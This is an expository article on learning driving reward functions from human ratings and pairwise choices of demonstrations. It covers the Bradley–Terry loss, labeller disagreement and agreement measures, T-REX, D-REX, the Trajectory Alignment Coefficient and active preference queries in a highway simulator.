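# Human Ratings and Pairwise Choices of Driving Demonstrations as Data for Reward Learning

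## How a judgement of a drive becomes a learned reward

Reward learning is a part of machine learning in which a program uses human data to estimate what a machine should aim for. For a driving system, the data may be demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or program driving, or people's judgements of those recordings. A demonstration can show good or bad driving. The people who judge it, called labellers, usually watch a clip of all or part of the drive and score it, or watch two clips side by side and pick the better one. A program then searches for a rule that would explain their answers, and the driving system trains on that rule.

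Labellers disagree with one another, use the same scale in different ways and change their minds. Researchers therefore also study which judgement format to ask for, what written criteria to give labellers, how to train them, and whether more consistent judgements lead to a better learned reward.

A few terms recur throughout. A drive is a sequence of states (where the car is, how fast it is going, where everyone else is), and that sequence is its trajectory. A reward function is a rule that gives each moment of the trajectory a number. The return is the sum of those numbers over the drive, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write as

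$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here τ is the trajectory, R the reward function, and s and a the state and action at each time step. In reinforcement learning, the usual training method, a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that raise its expected return. If the reward function ranks a bad drive above a good one, training will push the program towards the bad one.

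### The trouble with writing the reward by hand

Knox and colleagues give four reasons why a driving reward is hard to write. A drive has many attributes (progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, passenger comfort, effects on people outside the car), and the designer has to combine them into one number. The people with a stake in the drive weigh those attributes differently, and driving culture varies by region. Knox and colleagues found no rigorous method for telling whether one reward function serves those people better than another. Finally, much of a drive's value shows only at its end, so designers are inclined to add rewards for behaviour along the way that looks helpful, such as staying near the lane centre. At least 13 of the 19 publications reviewed did this. One penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a vehicle that is behaving erratically.

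Their simplest test compares two drives. In one, the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Anyone would choose the parked car, yet seven of the nine published reward functions for which the returns could be calculated gave the crash a higher return. This can happen, for example, if a reward function gives 1 point for every 10 metres of progress and subtracts 50 points for a collision. A car that crashes one kilometre into a two-kilometre trip then has a return of 100 − 50 = 50, while the parked car has 0.

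A larger penalty would fix that comparison, but the designer would have to decide how large. Knox and colleagues calculated, for each of the nine reward functions, the crash rate above which staying parked would score higher than driving. The lowest of these rates was still 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

The problem has persisted since their review. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) illustrates how a common reward design leads to catastrophe when a single stationary obstacle blocks the car's path, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes manual reward design as challenging and error-prone.

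### Copying drives and judging drives

Learning from recorded driving alone, without human judgements, limits the machine to the demonstrator's skill, as Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Some methods imitate the recorded behaviour directly, while others look for a reward function under which that behaviour is nearly the best possible. With either approach, if the demonstrator brakes late, late braking counts as good driving.

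Copying can also fail when the demonstrations are good. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a car that has learned to merge from a few demonstrations and then meets an aggressive driver unlike any in them. Matching the demonstrations closely then causes an accident. The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, even a perfect copy of someone's driving would be the wrong target.

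A ranking of drives can show the learner how to improve on all of them. Suppose three drives start braking 10, 15 and 20 metres before a stop line, all too late, and a labeller ranks the 20-metre drive first and the 10-metre drive last. A reward function that fits this order gives more reward for earlier braking, and a program trained on it may brake at 30 metres, which no demonstration did. It may also brake at 200 metres, because the three drives don't show where braking earlier stops being better. Brown and colleagues make the point formally. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes any set of demonstrations look optimal, so a method that only requires the demonstrations to look optimal cannot rule it out. A single pair of drives with unequal ranks is enough to rule it out. Their method, T-REX, learns from such rankings.

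### What labellers are asked for

Ratings use scales such as 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of difficult road situations from the driverless-car company Waymo, trained raters scored trajectories from 0 (worst) to 10 (perfect). The main alternative is the pairwise preference, in which a person chooses the better of two clips. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes related methods in which people pick the best of many clips, rank a whole set, or mark on a scale how much better one clip is than the other.

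A choice between two clips carries at most 1 bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues point out. A score from 1 to 5 can carry up to 2.3 bits, one from 1 to 10 up to 3.3, and one from 0 to 100 up to 6.7. Scores carry less than this when labellers are inconsistent, for example when someone gives the same drive 71 today and 64 next week. Knox and colleagues say that people find it difficult to score trajectories consistently, whereas saying which of two is better is "sometimes easy". Some comparisons are too close for anyone to answer usefully, such as whether a person would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, a question Bıyık and colleagues warn against.

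### From choices to a reward: the Bradley–Terry model

Pairwise preferences contain no numbers, so something has to connect them to returns. Nearly always this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each clip has a hidden value, here its return, and that the labeller is more likely to pick the clip with the higher one:

$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1}+e^{G_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}$$

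With returns of 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the first clip. Equal returns give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Under the model, labellers therefore contradict themselves often when two clips have similar returns and seldom when the returns are far apart.

Training starts with a reward function whose settings are arbitrary, computes these probabilities for every labelled pair, and adjusts the settings to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

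$$L=-\left[\,y\log P(1\succ 2)+(1-y)\log P(2\succ 1)\,\right]$$

Here y is 1 if the labeller chose the first clip and 0 if the second, and the loss is averaged over all pairs. In the 73% case, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first clip and 1.31 if not. If a label contradicts a gap of 3, the loss is 3.05, and this loss grows without limit as the gap widens.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns. Returns of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a learned return of 2 means nothing by itself. Lambert (2025) makes the same point about scores for text in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on language models. For drives, however, the reward is learned per moment, so adding a constant to every moment leaves the comparison unchanged only when the two clips are equally long; otherwise it favours one of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)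 describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences. It describes the result as a proxy, to be checked on held-out comparisons and on the behaviour it produces.

The missing upper limit can distort the learned reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) learned a reward for fast laps in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, with a single adjustable weight on forward progress. Under cross-entropy the weight settled at 0.5, because strong corrections from the pairs that the model got wrong cancelled those from the pairs it got right. A loss that levels off on badly misjudged pairs gave a weight of 7.0, and the cars trained with it averaged 271 seconds a lap, compared with 278 under cross-entropy. The labels came from lap times, so careless labelling did not cause the cancellation, but labellers who contradict one another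 could cause it too.

### From scores to a reward: two routes

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which deals with text, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) identify the two dominant ways of training a reward model as Bradley–Terry style, which uses preferences, and regression style, which uses ratings. Scores can be used for either.

The first route converts scores into pairs. If a labeller gave one drive a 9 and another a 6, the first drive wins the pair, and training proceeds as above. A set of 100 scores contains 4,950 pairs. Muslimani and colleagues converted human ratings of two simulated robot tasks this way and obtained an average of 5,700 and 9,900 pairs per annotator. These pairs are not separate judgements because they reuse the same scores, so one careless score among 100 affects all 99 pairs in which it appears. The conversion also discards the size of the gap, so 9 against 8 counts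 the same as 9 against 2, and equal scores produce no winner.

The second route, regression, fits the scores directly. The reward model outputs a number for each clip, and the loss is typically the squared distance between that number and the labeller's score. This preserves the size of the gaps between scores but assumes that those gaps accurately measure differences in quality. As a middle course, some losses treat the scores as rating classes. Comparisons of the two routes outside driving have had mixed results. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) tested both on the same text samples, with separately collected ratings and preferences, and regression performed much better. It also cites an earlier comparison, on models of around 70 billion parameters, that found little difference.

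### Two labellers, one order, different numbers

Suppose two labellers score the same three drives from 1 to 10.

| | Drive A | Drive B | Drive C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Labeller 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Both labellers rank A first, B second and C last, with the same gaps between scores, but labeller 2 scores each drive three points lower. Comparing scores across labellers can therefore put the drives in the wrong order. Labeller 1's 6 for C is higher than labeller 2's 5 for B, although both people think B is better. Labeller 1's 8 for B is likewise higher than labeller 2's 6 for A, and labeller 1's score for C ties with labeller 2's score for A. Of the six cross-labeller comparisons between different drives, three match the labellers' shared ranking, two reverse it and one is a tie.

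Regression on raw scores has the same problem whenever labellers see different drives. If labeller 1 scores only C and labeller 2 scores only A and B, the data contain a 6 for A, a 5 for B and a 6 for C, so the worst drive, C, has the same score as the best, A.

Real labellers can differ in how they use the same rating scale. In *SHOE* (2026), annotators used the same criteria to rate the similarity of interactions between people and objects from 0 to 4. One gave 0 more often than the others, another favoured 4, and two mostly gave scores near the middle.

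One repair is to standardise each labeller's scores. *TangoFlux* (2024), which used listeners' scores of generated audio, writes the formula as

$$z_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Labeller i's standardised score for item j is the raw score minus that labeller's mean, divided by that labeller's standard deviation. Labeller 1 has a mean of 7.67 and labeller 2 a mean of 4.67; both have a standard deviation of 1.25. Both labellers' scores become 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34, and every cross-labeller comparison is now correct. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) adds that dividing by the standard deviation matters too, since raters differ in how much of the range they use.

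Standardising assumes that the labellers saw drives of similar quality. If labeller 2 gave lower scores because the drives really were worse, the formula removes a real difference. Standardising also works poorly on coarse scales. *ReasonEdit* (2026), an image-editing paper, collected 1-to-5 scores and replaced each with its percentile among that annotator's scores before fitting a reward model by regression.

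The other repair is to form pairs only within one labeller's scores. Each labeller in the example then contributes A over B, A over C and B over C, which removes the effect of harshness without assuming anything about the means or spreads of their scores. However, two drives can no longer be compared directly unless the same labeller scored both.

### Measuring agreement

Whether the two labellers agree depends on the measure.

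| Measure | What it is | Value for the two labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | The share of clips that get the same score, or scores within a stated tolerance | 0%, exact or within one point |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement between two labellers beyond chance: (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) | −0.125 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement; allows many labellers, missing scores and larger penalties for larger gaps | 0.01, with squared gaps |
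| Rank correlation | How far two orderings match, from −1 to 1; Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order | 1 |
| Test–retest agreement | How far one labeller repeats the same judgement of the same clip on a later occasion | Needs a second round of scoring |

So the same six numbers can give no agreement or perfect agreement, depending on the measure. Rank correlation is the relevant measure for pairs built within each labeller, and alpha for regression on raw scores. Standardising the scores raises alpha to 1.

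Percent agreement can change a lot depending on how large a difference between scores still counts as agreement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two annotators scored each text from 1 to 5 using a rubric (written criteria for the scores). Their scores differed by one point 30.7% of the time and by two or more 17% of the time. They therefore agreed about 52% of the time if only identical scores count, or 83% if a one-point difference also counts, as it did in that work. Percent agreement that allows a one-point difference also doesn't track alpha closely. In a trial of 30 generated videos in *VideoScore2* (2025), all annotators' scores were within one point on 93% of the videos for each of two qualities, but alpha was 0.92 for one quality and 0.83 for the other.

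### Consistent is not the same as correct

All these measures concern consistency, and consistent ratings can still be wrong. If a camera angle hides a cyclist, every labeller may give a dangerous pass a 9, and give it a 9 again a month later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that labellers of text may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If enough labellers share a habit like that, it can raise agreement. The book also notes that reasonable annotators may disagree. In driving, two careful people can differ over how long to wait behind a slow tractor without either being wrong.

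Checking whether a judgement is correct requires an outside standard, which ordinary driving rarely has. In games, the score can serve as that standard. When Brown and colleagues had crowd workers compare clips of Atari games, their labels matched the true scores for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game.

The players in those clips were partly trained programs. Many of the "demonstrations" in this research come from software. Muslimani and colleagues took their fast laps from the opponents built into Gran Turismo 7, and the Waymo raters scored candidate trajectories plotted into a scene rather than human drives. Programs can produce bad driving cheaply and safely, at as many levels of skill as an experimenter wants. But their mistakes may not resemble a human driver's, and labellers who reliably spot a partly trained program may find two competent human drives much harder to tell apart.

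## Whole demonstrations ranked by crowd workers: T-REX

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) learns a reward function from a ranking of whole demonstrations. Brown and colleagues tested it in 2019 on simulated robots and Atari video games, including the car-racing game Enduro. Most of their experiments ranked the demonstrations by the true game score. In one experiment, crowd workers ranked them instead, and the workers did worst on Enduro.

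### From twelve ranked drives to a trained driver

For each game, Brown and colleagues trained a program on the real score with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and saved copies of it during training. Twelve of these copies each played one full game to produce the demonstrations. In Enduro, the program scored nothing for its first 3,000 training updates, so the copies for that game were all saved later.

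Next, a person or an automated method ranks the twelve games from worst to best. T-REX needs only this order, which the ranker can get by comparing demonstrations in pairs or rating each one on a scale.

Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network that has to learn from raw images. T-REX therefore picks two demonstrations at random, cuts a clip of the same length (50 to 100 observations) from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. It drew 6,000 such pairs for most games.

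The reward network takes four consecutive frames and outputs one number, the reward for that moment. Training adjusts the network with the Bradley–Terry loss until the better clip of each pair tends to have the higher return. Brown and colleagues blacked out the score and the number of lives. In Enduro, they also blacked out the part of the dashboard showing the car's position in the race. Otherwise, the network could have learned to base its rewards on the score instead of the driving.

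In the last step, a new player trains with PPO for 50 million frames, using the learned reward instead of the real score. That score is used only at the end, to measure how well the player does.

### Results with the true ranking

With the demonstrations in their true order, the T-REX player scored 586.8 on Enduro, about seven times the best demonstration's score of 84. The average demonstration scored 39.8, and two methods that imitate the demonstrations scored 8 and 0.28. The network gave its highest reward to frames that show the car passing another car, and its lowest to frames that show it falling behind.

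T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, though the demonstrations were weak. Its scores are averages over 30 plays for the best of three training runs. Brown and colleagues also include results from an earlier method by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), which had much better demonstrations. On Enduro, the best of those demonstrations scored 803, which is higher than T-REX scored, even though T-REX far outperformed its own demonstrations. The earlier method also used 3,400 preference labels and reached 1,200 on Enduro.

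T-REX fell short of the best demonstration in only one of the eight games, Hero, where it scored 0 against 13,235. Hero is a maze game in which the player blows up walls, rescues people and destroys enemies. T-REX beat novice human players at three games, but not at Ms Pacman or Montezuma's Revenge, which, like Hero, combine mazes with competing objectives. Ordinary driving also has competing objectives, so Enduro, where the aim is almost entirely to pass other cars, may be an unusually easy driving task.

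A high score is weak evidence that the learned reward is right. Pong counts among the seven successes, with a score of −2.0 compared with −6 for the best demonstration, but the learned reward wrongly gave higher returns to longer games that neither side clearly won. A driving reward with the same flaw might favour long trips over reaching the destination. In Q\*bert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly, yet the player scored over 32,000, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, by repeating a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations.

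### What happened when people did the ranking

For the human test, Brown and colleagues used the same demonstrations and hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers read a short description of the game's goal, watched two videos side by side and chose the better performance, or "Not Sure". Each pair received six labels, and the most common one became the training label. The team excluded pairs if the top labels tied or "Not Sure" was the most common, which left between 54 and 59 labelled pairs per game.

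| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Workers' labels that were correct | T-REX, workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 88.1% | 253.2 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 84.7% | 1,005.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 80.4% | 655.3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | 79.6% | −13.0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 63.0% | 3,457.2 |
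| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 58.6% | 0.03 |

Enduro's 58.6%, from the paper's appendix, is below the 63% to 88% range in the main text. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but it scored almost nothing on Enduro, where Brown and colleagues say the labels were too noisy.

The Enduro labels were correct for 34 of 58 pairs, even though six people had voted on each pair and ties had been removed. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight.

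Brown and colleagues expect their workers to be a worst case, since the workers had not made the demonstrations themselves and some may have clicked at random. But careless clicking is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Enduro, because the same procedure gave 88% on Breakout. The Enduro demonstrations were all weak, and it may be hard to tell one weak drive from another.

### How much noise is too much?

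In a separate experiment, Brown and colleagues deliberately added ranking errors for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as it can without falling. They put the nine worst demonstrations in the true order, then swapped random neighbours in the list so that some pairs were in the wrong order. T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs were wrong, or about five of the 36 pairs that nine demonstrations form.

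The Hopper result is compatible with the crowd test, where T-REX beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider with 37% of the labels wrong, because the two experiments measure different things. In Hopper, performance is averaged over nine runs and declines gradually, so 15% is roughly where the damage becomes noticeable, not where learning stops. The Atari figures are for the best of three runs, and that run only has to beat a poor demonstration, so T-REX can pass this test even when wrong labels have made the reward considerably worse.

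The effect of wrong labels also depends on whether the errors have a common cause. The label swaps in Hopper were random, and random errors push the reward function in different directions, so the correct majority can outweigh them. People's mistakes often aren't random. If workers overrate cars that weave through traffic, for example, their errors all favor weaving, and the network will learn to reward it.

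Label accuracy alone doesn't predict the outcome. Beam Rider had 34 correct labels and 20 wrong ones, and its player did as well as with perfect labels. Enduro had 34 correct and 24 wrong, and its player learned nothing. The Pong player did much worse with labels that were 80% correct than with perfect ones. Hero failed with perfect labels too, so we can learn little about the workers from its failure. Enduro was slow to learn even from the real score, so a slightly misleading reward may be enough to stop a player from making any progress.

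### Clips that inherit the rank of the whole drive

Cutting demonstrations into clips adds a second kind of noise. Suppose drive A is smooth for ten minutes and then hits a parked van, while drive B is jerky throughout but arrives. A labeller sensibly ranks B higher. T-REX may then pair a smooth minute of A with a jerky minute of B and label the jerky one as better.

The two kinds of noise combine. If the ranking of two whole drives is right 80% of the time, and a random clip from the better drive is the better clip 70% of the time, then a clip label is right 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time, assuming the two are independent. Errors from mismatched clips vary in direction and tend to average out over thousands of samples. Wrong rankings do more harm because each one is copied into every clip pair cut from those two drives, and all of those labels favor the worse drive. When 66 pairs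 of drives supply 6,000 clip pairs, each wrong ranking affects about 90 of them.

Brown and colleagues reduced the mismatch by requiring that the clip from the better game start no earlier than the clip from the worse one. This avoids comparing the opening of a good game with the late stages of a bad one, and it encourages a reward that rises as the game goes on. A rising reward suits games in which the player is usually further ahead at later times. It would suit a drive to work poorly, because the last kilometre is no better than the first.

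In Enduro, the only driving game in the set, the player could not score any points when trained with short clips. Brown and colleagues switched to 2,000 pairs of whole drives, keeping only every third to sixth frame. This left almost no clip noise, so the game's collapse under the workers' labels comes from the ranking of the whole drives.

More recently, Muslimani and colleagues tested the effect of clip length. They had experts rank whole races in Gran Turismo 7, then measured how well reward functions agreed with those rankings when applied to only a segment of each race. Segments of 500 time steps or more matched the experts about as well as full races did, and shorter segments matched them less well. The races ran from 2,040 to 12,407 steps, so 500 steps was about 4% of the longest race and 25% of the shortest.

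### D-REX: ranking without a ranker

Later in 2019, a follow-up method called D-REX removed people from the ranking step. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) explains that ranking can be "tedious and error prone" and that demonstrations of similar quality are hard to rank. Requiring a ranking also rules out the many existing recordings that nobody has ranked.

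D-REX first trains a program to copy the demonstrations. It then makes the copy worse by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. A drive with 20% random actions ranks above one with 40%, and drives with the same share tie. T-REX then learns a reward from these rankings. D-REX assumes only that the demonstrator is better than chance and that more randomness means worse performance, which held on average in the games and robot tasks the paper tested.

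On Enduro, D-REX scored 247.9 after learning from ten demonstrations, the best of which scored 134. Without human labels, it did far better than T-REX had with the crowd workers' labels, though its demonstrations were different and somewhat better. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks and failed on Pong.

D-REX does not judge the demonstrator's driving, as a person ranking the drives could. It always ranks the copy with the least noise first, so anything that the demonstrator does consistently and that random actions disrupt will look good. If a driver always follows too closely, the noisy copies will tend to lose that close gap, and the learned reward may favour tailgating.

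### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

T-REX uses a ranking to train a reward function. The same ranking can also test one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposed a measure for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and illustrated it with a simple driving scenario. It takes the pairs of drives that a person has compared, calculates each drive's return under the reward function, and counts how often the two agree on the better drive:

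$$\sigma_{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number that tie only for the person. If the reward function agrees with the person on 8 pairs out of 10 and disagrees on 2, the coefficient is 0.6. If it agrees on 7, disagrees on 1 and ties 2 that the person did not, the coefficient is 6/√80, or 0.67. The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. It can also be computed when the person has not ranked every drive against every other.

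Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people who write rewards by hand. Eleven practitioners each set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, while trying to match the preferences of an expert, one of the paper's authors. Players trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. These averages are unreliable because so few people took part. Of the five practitioners who didn't see the coefficient, four ended on 0% and one on 99%.

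The individual results also show that a reward function can put finished attempts in nearly the right order and still be a poor guide for a player learning from scratch. The player trained on one reward function with a coefficient of 0.68 never landed on the pad, while the player trained on another with 0.62 landed there every time. The game's default reward, also at 0.62, agreed with the expert less than any of the rewards learned from the expert's choices, but it was the only one of the compared methods to reach a 100% landing rate.

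### Soft-TAC and Gran Turismo 7

Soft-TAC, the levelling-off loss from the previous section, is a smoothed version of the coefficient. For each pair the loss is

$$L=1-y\tanh(\alpha\,\Delta G)$$

where ΔG is the first drive's return minus the second's, y is 1 if the person preferred the first drive and −1 if the second, and α sets how sharply the loss reacts to the gap. A single pair can never cost more than 2. With α at 1, a label that contradicts a gap of 10 costs 2 under this loss and 10 under cross-entropy.

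Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, wrong labels do not change which reward function is best, provided that each pair has less than a 50% chance of a wrong label and that some available reward function fits all the correct labels. Their experiments, however, used an α of 1. The proof also concerns the whole population of possible comparisons, of which a few dozen labels are a small sample. It doesn't cover pairs that most people misjudge, and a majority vote wouldn't correct those errors either.

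With ratings from real people, Soft-TAC did better than cross-entropy for six of seven raters on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). On Hopper there was no clear difference. The choice of rater could matter more than the choice of loss. Under cross-entropy, final returns on Reacher ranged from −14 with one person's ratings to −53 with another's.

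The Gran Turismo 7 experiments used two kinds of preference. For fast driving, a program ranked 56 solo drives by lap time, which gave 1,429 pairs. Soft-TAC's larger weight on forward progress produced faster cars, as the previous section described, but its reward function and the cross-entropy one ranked the drives almost identically, with coefficients of 0.97 and 0.965. Because the other weights in the reward stayed fixed, the larger weight on progress increased the importance of speed relative to the other terms, while hardly changing the order of the drives.

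The preferences for driving style came from domain experts, who watched 79 races by trained programs and ranked them from most aggressive to most timid using only the video. They ranked three to five races at a time, always with the same car, which produced 118 pairs. From these, Muslimani and colleagues learned two weights, one for overtaking and one for collisions, first with aggressive driving as the goal and then with timid driving.

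The two rewards trained very different drivers. In a three-lap race against 19 opponents, the aggressive Soft-TAC car averaged 24 collisions and the timid one averaged 1. Cars trained on the default reward and selected in the same two ways averaged 9 and 4. The aggressive reward had almost no penalty for hitting other cars, but the aggressive car's collisions did not improve its finishing place. Part of the difference between the aggressive and timid cars comes from selection, because the researchers picked the most aggressive or most timid version of each driver saved during training. None of the differences in timid driving between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

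The timid reward's coefficient was about −0.27, so it ranked more pairs against the experts' order than in line with it. This is probably because the program could adjust only two weights, neither of which could go below zero, while a fixed reward for progress gave higher scores to faster drives, which were usually less timid. Cars trained on the timid reward still drove timidly because it penalised collisions heavily and gave no reward for overtaking.

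## Simulated drives compared in pairs and on a slider

T-REX took its pairs from a fixed set of demonstrations. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) began a line of studies in which a program creates the pairs and uses the labeller's earlier answers to decide what to show next. Most of these studies use the same small driving simulator. The later ones try to get more information from each comparison, first by asking extra questions and then by having the labeller use a slider to show how much better one drive is.

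### A highway with two cars

The simulator shows a three-lane highway from above, with the labeller's car and one other. In the version used in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), the other car always starts in the right-hand lane and moves to the middle one. The labeller watches two possible drives for their car and picks the one they would want it to follow.

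The program describes each drive by a few features, which are numbers that each measure one aspect of the driving. Katz and colleagues used four: closeness to a lane centre, speed, heading and distance from the other car. The speed feature, for instance, is −(v − 1)², so it is highest at the target speed of 1 and falls off on either side. The return is a weighted sum of the features:

$$R(\tau)=w_1\Phi_1(\tau)+w_2\Phi_2(\tau)+\dots$$

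Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on are the features summed over the drive, and the weights w show how much the labeller cares about each. Researchers define the features in advance, so the program only needs to learn the weights.

Suppose drive A keeps its speed but passes close to the other car, scoring −0.1 for speed and −0.5 for distance. Drive B slows down and leaves more room, scoring −0.4 for speed and −0.1 for distance. A labeller who picks B cares enough about distance to accept the lost speed, which means the distance weight must be more than three quarters of the speed weight. The program can then discount every set of weights that doesn't meet this condition.

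### Choosing the next pair

The program starts by treating a wide range of possible weights as equally likely. Each answer lowers the probability of the weights that predicted the opposite choice but doesn't eliminate them, because the program's Bradley–Terry model allows for mistaken answers.

Sadigh and colleagues chose each pair by a rule called volume removal. The program estimates how much of the remaining probability each of the two answers would remove, and looks for the pair whose less useful answer removes the most. With a good pair, either answer rules out about half of the candidate weights. In simulation, this method reached the right reward faster than methods that did not choose pairs actively or did not create new drives for them.

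*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) points out that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical drives, although the answer gives no information about the weights. If the drives are identical, every set of weights gives each answer a 50% chance, and the formula counts either answer as removing half the probability. The method works in practice because the search usually settles on some other pair first, but it still tends to produce drives that are hard to tell apart.

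Their alternative is to maximise the expected information gain:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\right]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the labeller's weights. For identical drives, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. If half the candidate weights favour each drive and every labeller would find the choice obvious, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. People in the user tests found questions chosen this way easier.

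The same formula shows why a choice gives at most one bit: with two possible answers, the first term can't exceed 1 and the second can't be negative. If labellers choose according to their own weights only 80% of the time, even a perfectly balanced pair yields only 0.28 bits. Twenty such answers give at most 5.6 bits, enough to single out one set of weights from about 47, whereas twenty error-free answers could single out one from about a million.

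An informative pair of drives isn't always a sensible one to show a driver. Katz and colleagues give an example of a pair chosen by information gain. In one drive the car repeatedly crashes into the other vehicle, and in the second it leaves the road and reverses. They switched to drives that were each the best possible under some plausible set of weights, and paired sets of weights that were both likely and far apart.

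### Asking why, starting from a demonstration, adding a feature

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people, after each choice between two drives, which feature was most responsible for their preference. There were seven features, so the choice and the feature together had 14 possible values and could carry up to 3.8 bits. Ten students with at least a year's driving experience made 20 choices with the feature question and 20 without. The students then compared drives produced by the two learned rewards in ten new situations, and chose the drive learned with feature questions 74% of the time.

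In a small pilot, people's choices also fitted the model better when they were asked the feature question. For a return gap of 0.5, the fitted model gives the better drive a 94% chance of being chosen with the feature question and 69% without it. But the program picked different pairs for the two methods. The pairs shown with feature questions tended to differ in only a few features, which may have made them easier to compare. Explaining a choice may help people choose well, but the pilot can't separate that effect from the effect of easier pairs.

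DemPref, the method in Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, uses a demonstration to narrow the range of likely weights, then uses choices to refine it. In the driving simulator, 10 choices after one demonstration gave the same accuracy as 30 choices without one. A program using the true weights had produced the demonstration, so a person's demonstration might help less. In the user study, 15 people trained a robot arm and preferred one demonstration plus 15 choices to a method that relied on five demonstrations alone (p = 0.02).

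Palan and colleagues also tested rankings in the simulator. The program learned as much from a ranking of three drives as from a choice of the best of five. This is consistent with how much information each answer can carry. Three drives have six possible orders, so a ranking carries up to 2.6 bits, while a choice among five carries up to 2.3.

Earlier studies with the four hand-written features had produced almost the same preferred drive for everyone, so the features may have been too crude to capture personal style. Katz and colleagues kept these features and added a fifth, which a small neural network learned from each person's choices. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions for training and validation, then 75 more as a test. The fifth feature improved the prediction of test answers by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the original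 features already predicted best.

More detailed answers don't solve the problem that Katz and colleagues identified. If a labeller cares about something that no feature measures, such as whether the car ahead is pulling away, a more detailed answer only helps the program fit the wrong features more exactly.

### A slider between two drives

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) replaced the pairwise choice with a slider. The labeller watches two trajectories and drags the slider towards the better one, further if it is much better. The middle means no preference.

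To learn from the slider, the program needs a model of how people place it. For trajectories P and Q, the position without any noise is

$$\psi=\frac{R(P)-R(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

with a lower limit of −1 and an upper limit of 1. Here δ is the largest gap in return between any two available trajectories, according to that labeller's own weights. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the share of that gap at which the slider reaches its end. If δ is 10 and α is 1, a gap of 3 puts the slider at 0.3. A labeller with an α of 0.5 would put it at 0.6 for the same gap, and would move it all the way for any gap of 5 or more.

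Real answers are less exact, so the model adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then rounds to the nearest available position. The slider has 21 positions with steps of 0.1 and three with steps of 1, equivalent to "A", "B" and "about equal". Wilde and colleagues used the three-answer version as their comparison because a choice without the middle option did slightly worse.

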